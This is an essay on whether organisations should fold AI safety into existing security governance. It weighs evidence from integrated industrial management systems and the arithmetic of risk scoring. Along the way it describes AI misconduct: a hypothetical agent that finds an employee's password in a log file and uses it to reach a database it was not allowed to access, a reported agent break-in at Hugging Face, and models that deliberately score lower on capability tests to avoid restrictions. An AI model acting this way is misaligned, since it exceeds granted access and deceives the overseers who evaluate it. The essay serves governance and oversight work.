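# Folding AI safety into existing security governance or keeping it separate

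## What is being merged, and what merging means

Organisations that build or use advanced AI have to decide who manages the risk that an AI system will itself behave harmfully. Many already have security governance, the roles, rules and reviews that protect their systems and information, usually under a chief information security officer. Many also have a compliance programme, the procedures and records they use to meet laws and standards and show that they do. They can add this risk to these programmes or give it to a separate function with its own staff and rules. Industrial firms faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when those that already had a system for managing quality added others for the environment and worker safety, and had to decide whether to combine them.

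### Safety, security and the ground between them

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems' own behaviour. In debates about governance, it mostly concerns misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals or acts in ways that its developer or user did not intend. AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from people who would steal, corrupt or misuse them.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, found that some researchers treat security problems as part of AI safety and some security writers do the reverse. They warn that if academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security without saying so, but policymakers read the term narrowly, the rules will leave security out. Safety can be overlooked in a similar way inside a company, where a board told that "AI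 security" is in hand may assume that someone is also testing for misalignment.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent. Safety deals with unintended failure and security with deliberate attack. They give the example of a message sent down a line, where noise and an attacker may do identical damage but require very different defences. To guard against noise, the sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message that the receiver recalculates on arrival. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against attack requires a code that depends on a secret key.

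Qi and colleagues add that the two fields estimate risk differently. Analysts can often estimate the rate of accidents from past data. But attackers adapt, and a fault that would occur by accident once in a million runs may occur every time if an attacker can trigger it. Security analysts therefore prefer to plan for the worst case.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, to produce a sales report. The agent has no access to one of the databases it needs, so it finds an employee's password in an old log file, logs in, copies the figures and delivers the report. Nobody attacked the company, so by the test of intent this is a safety failure. Yet the agent entered a system without authorisation and took confidential data, and the security alert may look just like one set off by a thief. In Lin and colleagues' account,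 a security problem needs an asset, a vulnerability and an adversary. Here the database is the asset and the stray password is the vulnerability, but there is no adversary unless one counts the agent. The idea of random failure also fits the agent badly, because a system that keeps trying routes until one works will tend to find whatever weakness exists. OpenAI agents carried out a real break-in in July 2026, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

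Security teams have an older category, insider risk, which is the risk that someone or something with authorised access harms the organisation, on purpose or not. The case of the agent with the password fits this category fairly well and is also an alignment incident, an event in which an AI system acts against its developer's intent, whether or not it breaches security.

Some alignment incidents involve no security breach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their capabilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The models broke no access rule, so a team watching for intruders would have found nothing. Conversely, when someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security has failed, but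 the model may have behaved exactly as intended.

Loss of control is harder to define. It usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses nearly the same wording. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of events. On the loosest reading, it would include a chatbot that gets round one guardrail.

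Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed definitions of loss of control, found no consensus and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The agent with the password would be a deviation. Stix and colleagues also found that "loss of control" in cybersecurity documents can refer to unauthorised access to personal data, so a company that copied the phrase into its security risk register without a definition could record two unrelated risks under one name. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that misalignment is not the only possible cause, since an ordinary malfunction in a system with too much power could have the same result.

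### Management systems and their shared clauses

A management system is the set of policies, procedures, responsibilities, checks and reviews an organisation uses to control one kind of risk or quality. Many follow a four-step cycle of plan, do, check and act. According to Amtivo's *What is the Plan, Do, Check, Act (PDCA) cycle?*, the physicist Walter Shewhart invented the cycle in the 1920s and W. Edwards Deming popularised it in the 1950s.

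For example, a security team managing access to a customer database plans by deciding which jobs need access, then grants it on that basis. Months later, an auditor checks the accounts against the staff list and finds accounts belonging to people who have left. The team acts by closing those accounts and changing the leaving procedure to prevent the same fault, and the next round of planning starts from the new procedure.

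The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for management systems. ISO (2021) requires the committees that write them to follow a "harmonized structure" of identical clause numbers, clause titles and core text, with common terms and definitions. Each committee then adds the requirements of its own subject. Clause 6 is always planning and clause 8 is always operation. As the certification body DQS sets out, clause 9 holds measurement, internal audit and management review, and clause 10 holds the correction of faults. The steps of the cycle thus sit in the same place in every standard. Five of them matter most here:

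- ISO 9001 covers quality, meaning the consistent supply of products and services that satisfy customers and the law. ISO (2026) launched the current edition on 16 September 2026.
- ISO 14001 covers an organisation's effects on the environment. It too has a new edition, according to ESG Today's *ISO Releases New Version of Flagship Environmental Management Standard*.
- ISO 45001 covers health and safety at work.
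- ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, including cybersecurity and privacy.
- ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI, and ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products or services.

An organisation that meets several of these standards with one set of policies, audits and reviews has an integrated management system. ISO designed the common structure with such organisations in mind and wants its standards to make combined audits easier.

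The structure has limits that matter for AI safety. ISO forbids its committees to include test methods or performance levels, which it describes as the "setting of limits", in a management system standard. A company can therefore meet both ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 and still have to decide for itself how dangerous a model must be before it halts a release. ISO also lets a committee define "risk" more specifically for its own subject, so two programmes can share every clause heading but use different definitions of risk.

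### Three things that can merge separately

Wilkinson and Dale's *Integrated management systems* (1999) reviewed the literature on combining quality, environmental and safety systems. It found that writers disagreed about what integration meant and how to achieve it, and concluded that definitions were urgently needed. Much of the confusion clears up if one specifies whether the merger involves documents and procedures, staff and reporting lines, or the criteria and authority for decisions.

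A hypothetical developer illustrates the difference. It has 600 employees, including 40 in security and 12 in AI safety, and a certified ISO 27001 system. The certificate means an outside auditor has checked the company's information security procedures against the standard, but it doesn't cover the safety team's tests for misalignment.

This developer could merge documents within weeks by having the safety team use the security team's incident form, risk register and filing system. Nobody would get a new manager. It could instead merge staff by moving the 12 under the chief information security officer, and keep the rule that the head of AI safety must approve every release. Or it could leave the 12 with their own manager and budget, but have them score every risk on the security team's scale and have the chief information security officer make every release decision. The safety team would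 then have lost its power to decide anything, which the unchanged organisation chart would not show.

In practice companies combine these changes to different degrees.

| Degree of integration | What the two teams share | What AI safety keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared paperwork | Templates, filing, incident form | Staff, manager, budget, tests, decisions |
| Coordinated work | Also audit dates, reviews and a single place to report incidents | Staff, manager, budget, tests, decisions |
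| Parallel teams under one executive | Also a senior manager and a common report to the board | A named head, a budget line, its own tests and criteria |
| Single department | Also budget, staff, risk scores and sign-off | Whatever the head of the department chooses to protect |

*Building Trust* (2024) recommends something close to parallel teams, with "distinct yet parallel structures" for AI safety and AI security inside one AI risk function, and collaboration where their work overlaps. In a single department at the invented developer, the 12 safety specialists would be less than a quarter of the 52 staff. The table describes only the usual pattern, since decision criteria can merge at any degree, even when the teams share nothing else.

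### Who is merging, and into what

The stakes depend on the kind of organisation. A frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose models, can change how a model learns, test it before anyone uses it, and hold back its release. An organisation that only deploys AI, such as a hospital that buys an assistant from a developer, can do little of this, but it does control the setting. The *International AI Safety Report* names three features of the setting that affect the risk of loss of control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on similar factors, and their recommendations include the old security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires.

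Security departments already manage access and permissions for people and software. If a deployer has no AI safety staff and doesn't give the work to its security department, nobody may do it. The rest of the argument applies mostly to frontier developers, which have AI safety specialists whose work a merger could weaken.

At a frontier developer, safety can also merge into research instead of security. Researchers understand how models learn and can build good tests for misalignment, but they also want the model finished, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that competition may force companies to trade off faster releases against risk reduction. A safety team inside research may therefore keep its expertise but lose its independence. Inside security, it is more likely to lose expertise than independence. Security staff do not build the product, and refusing requests is part of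 their job, but they specialise in attackers. Qi and colleagues observe that security work sometimes pays less attention to the type of harm that follows a failure than to protecting the system.

### The case for each side

One argument for merging is that safety depends on security. An emergency shutdown mechanism is of little use if an intruder can disable it, which is why Lin and colleagues call security a prerequisite for safety. Separate teams can also work against each other. The Open University's *Why integrate management systems?* gives the example of walls around a compressor house, which reduce noise for workers but may let gas collect and catch fire. Similarly, making an AI model more transparent helps safety staff find faults in it but may show attackers where it is weak. A security programme also already has audits, an incident process and a place in the budget, which a new safety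 team would otherwise have to establish. Lin and colleagues want one risk framework for both fields, with teams that mix safety engineers and security experts. But they argue from definitions and analogies, and offer no data from organisations that have tried this.

The case for separation rests on dilution, meaning that a specialist risk gets less attention, expertise, money or authority once it is managed together with other risks. Phishing and stolen passwords need attention every week. Severe loss of control over AI has never happened, and experts disagree about whether it could, but it might be catastrophic. A manager with one budget for both therefore has good reasons each week to spend it on phishing and passwords. Industrial safety engineers see a version of this problem between personal safety (preventing common injuries such as falls and cuts) and process safety (preventing rare,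 catastrophic releases, fires and explosions). The nuclear sector has historically handled safety and security through separate negotiations, treaties and policies. Qi and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency now wants the two communities to collaborate and share more knowledge, which falls well short of merging them.

### What would count as neglect

A separate team can neglect AI safety just as a merged one can, so the organization chart doesn't show whether the subject is being neglected. People outside the team can tell whether a merger has diluted the work by comparing five signs before and after it.

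One is that misalignment has no named owner. At the invented developer, nobody could say which of the 52 people in the security department is responsible for it. Naming the whole department would not be enough, because each person could assume that someone else was looking.

Another is that nobody runs tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes what such tests involve. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight, and watch what it does. Many of the most worrying examples of misaligned behaviour come from staged situations like these. A company that stages none will have little evidence of misalignment until something goes wrong in use, and its risk register may show a low score only because it hasn't tested.

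Tests need people and computing time, so another sign is that testing has no budget, or has one that the department can move to a security emergency without asking anyone.

The remaining signs concern decisions. A threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that obliges the organisation to act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or delaying the release. Without one, a launch can go ahead on schedule even after staff report a bad result. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a test, a training run or a release. Someone at the invented developer must hold this power for misalignment, and must be able to use it when no attacker is involved and no security rule has been broken. If the chief information security officer may stop a release only for a security breach, that officer has no grounds to act when a model hides its abilities during testing.

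## What integrated quality, environmental and safety systems have achieved

Industrial firms have been combining management systems since the 1990s, so their experience could show whether a merger weakens specialist work. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most studies of integration ask managers how it went, and most studies that count injuries compare firms that adopted a single standard with firms that did not. A direct test would follow firms that all run the same systems and compare how accidents changed at those that merged them and those that kept them separate, but such studies are hard to find.

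### Experience in the chemical industry

A fault at a chemical plant can injure workers, pollute a river and spoil a product all at once, so the industry has a practical reason to combine its systems. Ian Waldram, a consultant, examined the results in *Integrated Management Systems (IMS)* (2005), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Drawing on interviews and other evidence, he concluded that a suitable standard, properly put into practice, can bring continual improvement in health and safety at work, but he also reported cases where it had made very little difference.

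Waldram was most specific about expertise. If a firm runs an integrated system without competent health and safety advisers and auditors, its results are likely to vary, even when managers are fully committed and employees take part. Safety management standards require that commitment and participation, so a firm can meet those requirements and still get poor results because it lacks expertise. Interviews can show that this happens, but not how often. Waldram also recommended that chemical firms use Responsible Care, their industry's management standard, because it already contained most of the other good practices he had identified.

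In June 2001 about 90 experts from industry, government and universities met in Seoul to discuss the same question, and the OECD (2002) published their conclusions. They agreed that integration generally improves performance in safety, health, environment and quality. The benefits they listed included fewer procedures for a single operation, fewer audits, better communication between departments and fewer incidents that share a root cause. But they defined quality broadly enough to include the quality of safety, health and environmental management. A good quality system by that definition already includes good safety management, so the finding that the two work well together is partly circular. Several participants were also describing systems that their own organisations had built, and were presumably inclined to judge them favourably.

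The experts admitted that the benefits were hard to quantify. They also accepted that integration can shift attention from one discipline to another, lower all of them to the standard of the least developed, and make audits more complex. They warned that some firms focus so much on writing procedures for an integrated system that they lose sight of its purpose.

Anders Jacobsson, a Swedish risk engineer, examined these problems in a discussion paper that the OECD published with the conclusions. The views were his own, and he used "quality" in the narrower sense of the quality of a firm's products and services. He favoured combining safety, health and the environment because all three are meant to protect people and nature, and a single accidental release can harm both. A combined system could also help resolve conflicts between the three areas, such as when a workplace safety measure damages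 the environment.

He was much warier of adding these three to a quality system. In his experience, safety often lost attention once a firm formally made it part of one, and he wrote that quality had dominated in many cases. This was partly because firms normally had a quality system already, and most of these systems followed ISO 9001 closely. The 1994 edition of that standard lacked some things that safety work depends on: continual improvement in performance, compliance with legislation, attention to people other than customers and suppliers, and any treatment of risks, abnormal conditions and emergencies. Safety staff therefore had to fit emergency planning into a structure that made no provision for it. The 2000 edition dealt with improvement and legislation.

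A security programme would probably add AI safety in the same way, to an existing system whose forms and categories were designed with an attacker in mind.

Jacobsson also explained how levelling down happens. He distinguished organisations with a "rule-book" culture, which rely on detailed instructions, from those with a "procedural" culture, which use more general procedures, and those with a "behavioural" culture, which rely mostly on competence and training. Different disciplines within one firm often have different cultures. Suppose experienced plant engineers investigate any odd reading on their own initiative, while the quality department works from checklists. The engineers' judgement is harder to write into a common procedure than the checklist is, so the merged system will tend to keep only what can be written down. Jacobsson thought levelling down more likely than levelling up,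 and he did not think a firm could overcome large cultural differences by creating common procedures.

Where a firm runs its merged system from also affects which risks get attention. Jacobsson observed that occupational health tends to dominate in systems run from individual plants, which neglect global environmental issues, and that the reverse may happen in systems run from headquarters. He thought the worst outcome was for a firm to impose the objectives of a secondary discipline on its main one, such as quality objectives on safety at a chemical plant. Such a system would perform badly even though "administratively it could still look good". He named security as a possible partner for safety, health and the environment, provided people manage the disciplines according to common values.

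All of this evidence comes from practitioners who had seen these systems at work. Their account of how dilution happens is plausible, but it includes no rates and no comparison with firms that kept their systems separate.

### What managers say about integration

Much of the survey evidence comes from Spain. Bernardo, Casadesus and colleagues, in *Management Systems*, studied 362 Spanish organisations that all had at least ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 in place. They asked how far each had merged its resources, documentation and procedures, and classed 310 as fully integrated. The questions covered paperwork and people but not authority over decisions. The survey measured only the degree of integration, so it cannot show whether firms with merged systems did better.

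In *Implementing integrated management systems in chemical firms*, Simon, Bernardo Vilamitjana and Karapetrovic (2013) asked firms about the results of integration. In 2010 they wrote to the person responsible for quality or environmental management at 176 firms in Catalonia, and 76 replied. Of these, 62% had fully integrated their systems, 22% had partly integrated them and 16% had kept them separate. The paper lists 13 of the 17 chemical firms as partly integrated and only two as fully integrated, yet it reports no significant difference between chemical firms and the rest. That is hard to reconcile with these counts, which imply that about three-quarters of the other firms were fully integrated. The paper may have swapped the counts for partly and fully integrated chemical firms.

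The managers rated twelve possible benefits of integration from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Better use of audit results scored highest, averaging 3.85, followed by the firm's image at 3.77 and simpler tasks at 3.76. Employee motivation averaged 3.03, and greater stakeholder involvement came last at 2.75. The managers also rated fifteen difficulties on the same scale. Lack of human resources scored highest at 3.19, followed by lack of employee motivation at 2.81.

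These scores are managers' perceptions, and presumably many of those managers had carried out the merger themselves. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation, because the twelve benefits did not include a fall in accidents, injuries or pollution, and the fifteen difficulties did not include a loss of attention or authority for one of the merged disciplines. The nearest difficulty was a lack of specialised auditors, which scored 2.61. A firm where integration had badly weakened safety work could have answered every question truthfully without revealing it. Simon and colleagues also left the twelve unintegrated firms out of the rest of the analysis, so there is no group to compare the scores with.

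The researchers also visited some of the firms, including one with 31 employees that made chemicals for the paper industry. The same manager, director and inspectors handled both its quality and environmental systems. It had merged the two systems' policy, objectives, manual and procedures, but only some of their work instructions and records. The integration went smoothly, helped by staff who already knew what the standards required. Without sharing staff, a firm this small might have no specialist at all.

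Pooling the surveys does not remove these weaknesses. Bernardo Vilamitjana, Simon and Tarí (2015), in *Benefits of management systems integration*, searched four databases, found 59 empirical papers on combining ISO 9001 with ISO 14001 and kept 18. To qualify, a paper had to refer to an integrated system's benefits to business results, so one that reported only harm would have been excluded. Nine of the 18 papers reported a better company image and three reported better risk management. The review lists several dozen benefits, from less bureaucracy to easier communication, none of them about accidents or injuries.

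One of the 18 studies, *Taxonomic proposal for integration levels of management systems based on empirical evidence* (Abad, Dalmau and Vilajosana, 2014), set out to classify the levels of integration that firms adopt and relate them to benefits. According to the review, it found more motivated and more competent staff, less bureaucracy, cheaper internal audits and a competitive advantage. The finding on motivation is hard to reconcile with the Catalan survey, where motivation was among the lowest-rated benefits and lack of motivation was among the main difficulties. A firm can measure its internal audit costs, but most of the other benefits are judged by opinion.

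There is a little evidence on how well integrated systems designed by consultants and academics cover safety. *Benchmarking of Three Integrated Management System Models in Respect to Occupational Health* compares three published models with 28 elements of a good health and safety system, taken from ISO 45001 and international and American guidelines. One of the researchers gave each model two points for an element it fully addressed, one for an element it partly addressed and none for an element it omitted. The three models scored about equally on leadership, performance measurement and continuous improvement, which every management system includes. All three had gaps in worker participation, legal compliance, operational control, and hazard and risk management.

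This was a desk exercise that involved no actual companies, but the gaps are roughly where one would expect them. Someone who combines several standards into a single system starts from what they have in common, so knowledge specific to one field, such as how to identify a particular hazard, is easily left out. For AI safety, the corresponding loss would be the method for testing whether a model hides its abilities, while the meeting schedule and document templates would be kept.

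### Injuries after adopting a single standard

Studies that count injuries are better at separating results from impressions, but they mostly examine whether a firm gets safer when it adopts any formal system, rather than whether integrating systems helps.

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005) reviewed this research for the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*. Their search of seven databases produced 4,807 studies. Only 18 were relevant enough to assess in detail, and nine of those were of at least moderate quality. They define a safety management system as an "integrated set of organizational elements", but "integrated" here means that the parts of the safety system fit together, not that safety is merged with quality.

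All nine studies reviewed by Robson and colleagues reported positive results. Four looked at systems that firms adopted voluntarily, and their findings included more hazard reporting by employees and falls of 23% and 52% in workers' compensation premiums. Three of these four covered a single workplace each, and the reviewers suspected that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The other five looked at systems required by law in Norway and Canada, and their findings included fewer injuries that led to lost working time. The reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against safety management systems. By then, many of the firms in the Spanish surveys were merging their safety management systems with other systems.

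Two studies examine whether ISO 9001, a quality management standard, affects workplace safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compares Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* covers 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and finds that a 1% rise in a country's number of certificates is associated with a 0.04% fall in its rate of occupational injury. At that rate, doubling the number of certificates would go with a fall of about 3%. The link was stronger in countries where the law protected workers' rights poorly. Because the study compares whole countries, it cannot show whether the certified firms were the ones that became safer.

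Neither study tests integration, since a firm can adopt ISO 9001 without changing its safety department. They do bear on one of Jacobsson's worries, that attention to quality drives out attention to safety. If that happened routinely, injuries should have risen among the adopters, but they fell. The effect is small, though, and it concerns ordinary injuries, some of which come from the same untidy working practices that spoil products.

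The most rigorous of the injury studies concerns OHSAS 18001, the health and safety standard on which ISO 45001 is based. A certificate shows only that a workplace has certain procedures. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines whether certified workplaces also have fewer injuries. It combines certification records from 1995 to 2016, obtained from some of the world's largest certification bodies, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces.

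Certified workplaces might have fewer injuries because certification makes them safer, or because safer workplaces are more likely to apply, which is called a selection effect. To separate the two, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed in each group. As an invented example, suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 5 to 4.5 at uncertified workplaces, a 10% drop, and from 4 to 2.88 at certified ones. The initial difference between 5 and 4 is selection. The same 10% drop would have taken certified workplaces to 3.6. They ended 20% below that, and this further drop is the estimated effect of certification.

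The study found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification reduced the total number of cases by an estimated 20%, and cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties by 24%. The method cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, a new manager who cares about safety may bring in other improvements along with the certificate, and the estimate would include the effects of those improvements too. Researchers in other countries have looked for an improvement after certification and found none.

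Viswanathan and colleagues consider their result promising evidence for ISO 45001 too. That is reasonable for the injuries they counted, but it depends on the two standards being similar. Like the studies of ISO 9001, theirs compares having a certified system with not having one. A workplace could be certified with either a separate safety department or a single department for everything, so the 20% is an average over whatever mix of the two was in the data.

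### Why such studies cannot detect a change in catastrophes

If someone ran the missing study comparing plants that have merged systems with plants that have separate ones, it would probably settle the question for ordinary injuries. It would be very unlikely to settle it for explosions and large toxic releases, because there would be too few of them to compare.

The following numbers are an illustration. Assume that a major accident happens once in every 1,000 site-years, a site-year being one plant operating for one year. Researchers follow 200 plants with integrated systems for five years, which makes 1,000 site-years, so they should expect one major accident if integration makes no difference. If integration doubles the risk, they should expect two. The actual number will vary by chance. For rare, independent events, the probability of seeing exactly *k* when the expected number is *m*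 is *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!, a formula known as the Poisson distribution. It gives these results:

| Major accidents seen in five years | If the risk is unchanged | If the risk has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

The chance of seeing at most one major accident at the 200 plants in five years is 74% if integration is harmless and 41% if it has doubled the risk. A researcher who sees one accident or none therefore cannot tell which is true. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she should still put the chance that the risk has doubled at 27% after no accidents and 42% after one.

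Researchers would need a great deal more data to detect a doubled accident rate. With 10,000 site-years, for instance 2,000 plants over five years, they would expect 10 accidents at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If they treated 16 or more accidents as a warning, they would have less than a 5% chance of a false alarm and about an 84% chance of detecting a doubled rate. This assumes that they know the normal rate exactly. If they had to estimate it from a second group of plants with separate systems, they would need roughly 18,000 site-years in each group. Plants also change their equipment, owners and staff over such periods, and any of these changes could affect the risk more than the management system does.

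Ordinary injuries are far easier to study. If each of the 200 plants has ten injuries a year, the five-year total is 10,000, and chance alone would typically move it by a hundred or so. A 20% reduction would remove 2,000 injuries, far more than chance could plausibly explain. But a merger that achieved this might also have doubled the risk of an explosion, and the study would still show a large improvement in safety. Managers can likewise mistake a low injury rate at a single plant for a low risk of explosion, as they did at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion of 2005.

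The problem is worse for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of chemical plants. Suppose, again for illustration, that ten developers each faced a one in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic loss of control. The chance of no catastrophe at any of them over ten years would be about 90%. If merging AI safety into security doubled the risk at all ten, that chance would fall to about 82%. A decade without disaster would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the merger had been wise, although executives would be tempted to cite it.

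### Cost, coverage and dilution

The evidence on cost mildly favours merging. Managers in the surveys rate simpler tasks and better use of audits fairly highly as benefits, and the experts in Seoul expected savings from having fewer documents and combining audits. Neither source gives measured savings compared with firms that kept their systems separate. The OECD workshop called merging difficult, time-consuming and resource-intensive work that diverts staff from other responsibilities, and a shortage of people was the main difficulty in Catalonia. The burden is greatest for a small team. If two of the 12 AI safety specialists at the invented developer spent six months fitting their procedures into the security team's system, the group would lose a twelfth of its working capacity for the year.

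On coverage, the injury studies give some support for having a formal system rather than none, at least for harms frequent enough to be counted and corrected. A deployer without AI safety staff would therefore have good reason to expect that adding AI agents to its security department's audits and incident reports would catch more of the common failures, such as an agent using a password it should not have. The studies give no reason to expect the same for rare failures.

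The evidence is weakest on dilution. Practitioners describe it in some detail, and three published models for integration cover hazard management only thinly, as the practitioners' account would predict. But none of these studies measured how often dilution happens or how much harm it does, and the surveys that seem to show integration working well included no questions about it. Those surveys therefore can't support an executive's argument that industry has merged its systems for decades without ill effect. Opponents who say that merging has made plants more dangerous have no figures either.

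In these circumstances, Waldram's point about competent advisers and auditors deserves more weight than a finding from interviews normally would, because a company can check their competence without waiting for accidents. An auditor trained only in information security could confirm that the developer ran its misalignment tests on the planned dates and filed the results correctly, but might not realise that the tests were too easy to reveal anything.

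## How security risk assessment handles misalignment

Security departments decide what to work on by assessing risks. They list what the organisation needs to protect, identify threats and vulnerabilities, score each risk for likelihood and impact, and treat the ones that score above a threshold. If a company merges AI safety into security, misalignment will go through the same process, and whether anyone works on it will depend partly on its score.

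The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance on how to do this for AI. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes for a security programme to achieve. In the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the list and note where AI changes the work. They assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and needs to fit AI into it, so the draft gives a good idea of what merging would involve.

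### Looking for an attacker and a flaw

The assessment begins with an inventory of assets, which for AI include models, agents, prompts and data. Megas and colleagues expect organisations to need new classifications for these. An inventory works well for the theft of model weights, because a security team can record where the weights are and who can reach them. But it treats the model as something to protect, whereas in a case of misalignment the model is the source of the harm. The thing at risk may be something like the developer's ability to shut the model down. A team could add that ability to the inventory, but an analyst who starts from servers and databases is unlikely to think of it.

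Next the analyst identifies threats. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's capabilities, goals and access. The analyst might assume an attacker who knows everything about the AI model, knows its design but not its weights, or can only send it queries and read the answers. None of these assumptions covers an AI model that causes harm when nobody is attacking. Tallam assigns that problem to AI safety and, like Lin and colleagues, treats security as the foundation for AI safety. This view gives a good reason to fund security, but it doesn't add misalignment to the threats the security team assesses.

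Megas and colleagues come closer to treating misalignment as a threat. They point out that systems based on language models can operate autonomously, can sometimes run arbitrary code, and may produce unexpected output on inputs unlike their training data. They advise organisations to consider uncertainty about autonomous behaviour alongside other threats, but their example is a system that someone manipulates into running code. An analyst could take the advice as a reason to list "agent acts against its instructions" as a separate threat, but would list another kind of attack if they followed the example.

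The analyst then looks for vulnerabilities. In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a specific flaw, which the team fixes by installing a patch and checking that it worked. Misalignment arises in training and may be spread across billions of parameters, so there is no faulty line of code to replace. Megas and colleagues accept that some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or its training data. They add that it can be impossible to predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing the result. A developer that retrains a model to stop one bad behaviour should therefore repeat its tests for the others, which few security teams would expect to do after a patch.

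### Scoring likelihood and impact

Under the framework, organisations should record the "impacts and likelihoods of threats exploiting vulnerabilities", but someone assessing misalignment may by this point have no threat or vulnerability to enter. Analysts also like to base likelihood on past incidents, and Megas and colleagues direct them to shared sources such as the AI Incident Database and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Unlike phishing, severe loss of control has no record of past incidents, and an analyst who has to enter a number will probably choose the lowest one. Lesser alignment incidents have happened, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is hard to say how much they raise the odds of severe loss of control.

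The invented developer with 600 employees might score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and treat every risk that scores 8 or more. All the scores are illustrative.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | 3 | 15 | Treat |
| Theft of model weights | 2 | 5 | 10 | Treat |
| Loss of control | 1 | 5 | 5 | Accept |

The company gave loss of control the highest possible impact score, but a risk with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 5. Because the threshold is 8, the company will drop every risk in the lowest likelihood class, however severe the consequences.

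Expected loss, the average loss per year over a very long period, gives the opposite ranking. Suppose the company suffers five phishing losses a year at $0.2 million each, for a total of $1 million. Suppose also that loss of control has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion. Its expected loss is then $100 million a year, a hundred times that of phishing, although it scored a third as high.

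The two methods disagree because the scores compress large differences unevenly. A $10 billion loss is 50,000 times as large as a $0.2 million one, but the impact scale stops at 5, so they are only two steps apart. Five events a year is 500 times as frequent as one a century, and these are four steps apart on the likelihood scale. If every step on both scales meant a factor of ten, loss of control would be 2.7 steps below phishing on likelihood and 4.7 steps above it on impact. The company should then add the scores instead of multiplying them, because multiplying two quantities means adding their powers of ten. Loss of control would score two steps higher overall, which matches the factor of 100 between the expected annual losses.

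In the last stage, the company decides what to do about each risk. It can reduce the risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, pass it to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it. In the example, the company by default accepts the risk of loss of control, which stays on the register with nobody working on it.

The NIST draft would not necessarily prevent this. At the step where an organisation combines likelihood and impact to set its priorities, Megas and colleagues write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply" to securing AI systems, a phrase they use when they have identified no considerations unique to AI. In their entry on scoring methods, however, they say that AI systems are generally less predictable than other software, so the method for calculating and ranking their risks should also differ. They give no formula there, and a company could follow that advice in good faith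 and keep its five-by-five table.

### Better arithmetic and an unknown probability

Someone who favours merging can reply that the scoring rule is at fault. A separate AI safety team could use the same table and get the same score of 5. A merged department could replace the table with expected losses, extend the impact scale, or require an owner and a treatment plan for any risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. Megas and colleagues also advise organisations to review their tolerance for AI risk often, which could help them notice the problem. A shared register also makes risks easier to compare. An executive who sees phishing at $1 million and loss of control at $100 million on the same page can tell that the budget is in the wrong place. If each department kept its own register, perhaps nobody would compare the two.

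The reply is right about the table, but the expected loss depends on the 1% probability, which nobody knows. If the true chance is 10% a year, the expected loss is $1 billion. At 0.01% it is $1 million, the same as phishing, and at 0.001% it is $100,000. Past records can rule out only the highest of these values. A decade without a catastrophe at ten developers would be strong evidence against 10%, but it would be likely at 0.1% or anything lower, so it would not help distinguish among those lower values. Whoever chooses the probability therefore largely determines the expected loss, and in a merged department that person may also be responsible for the phishing budget.

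The company can make a decision without knowing the exact probability. Suppose that a programme of misalignment tests and safeguards would cost $5 million a year and halve the risk of a $10 billion loss. It would pay for itself if the chance of that loss were above 0.1% a year, so the company only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold. That is still a judgement call, and the halving is a guess as well. The relevant evidence includes how models behave in staged tests and how much access they have in practice. Security staff know about access, but they would need help to interpret the tests.

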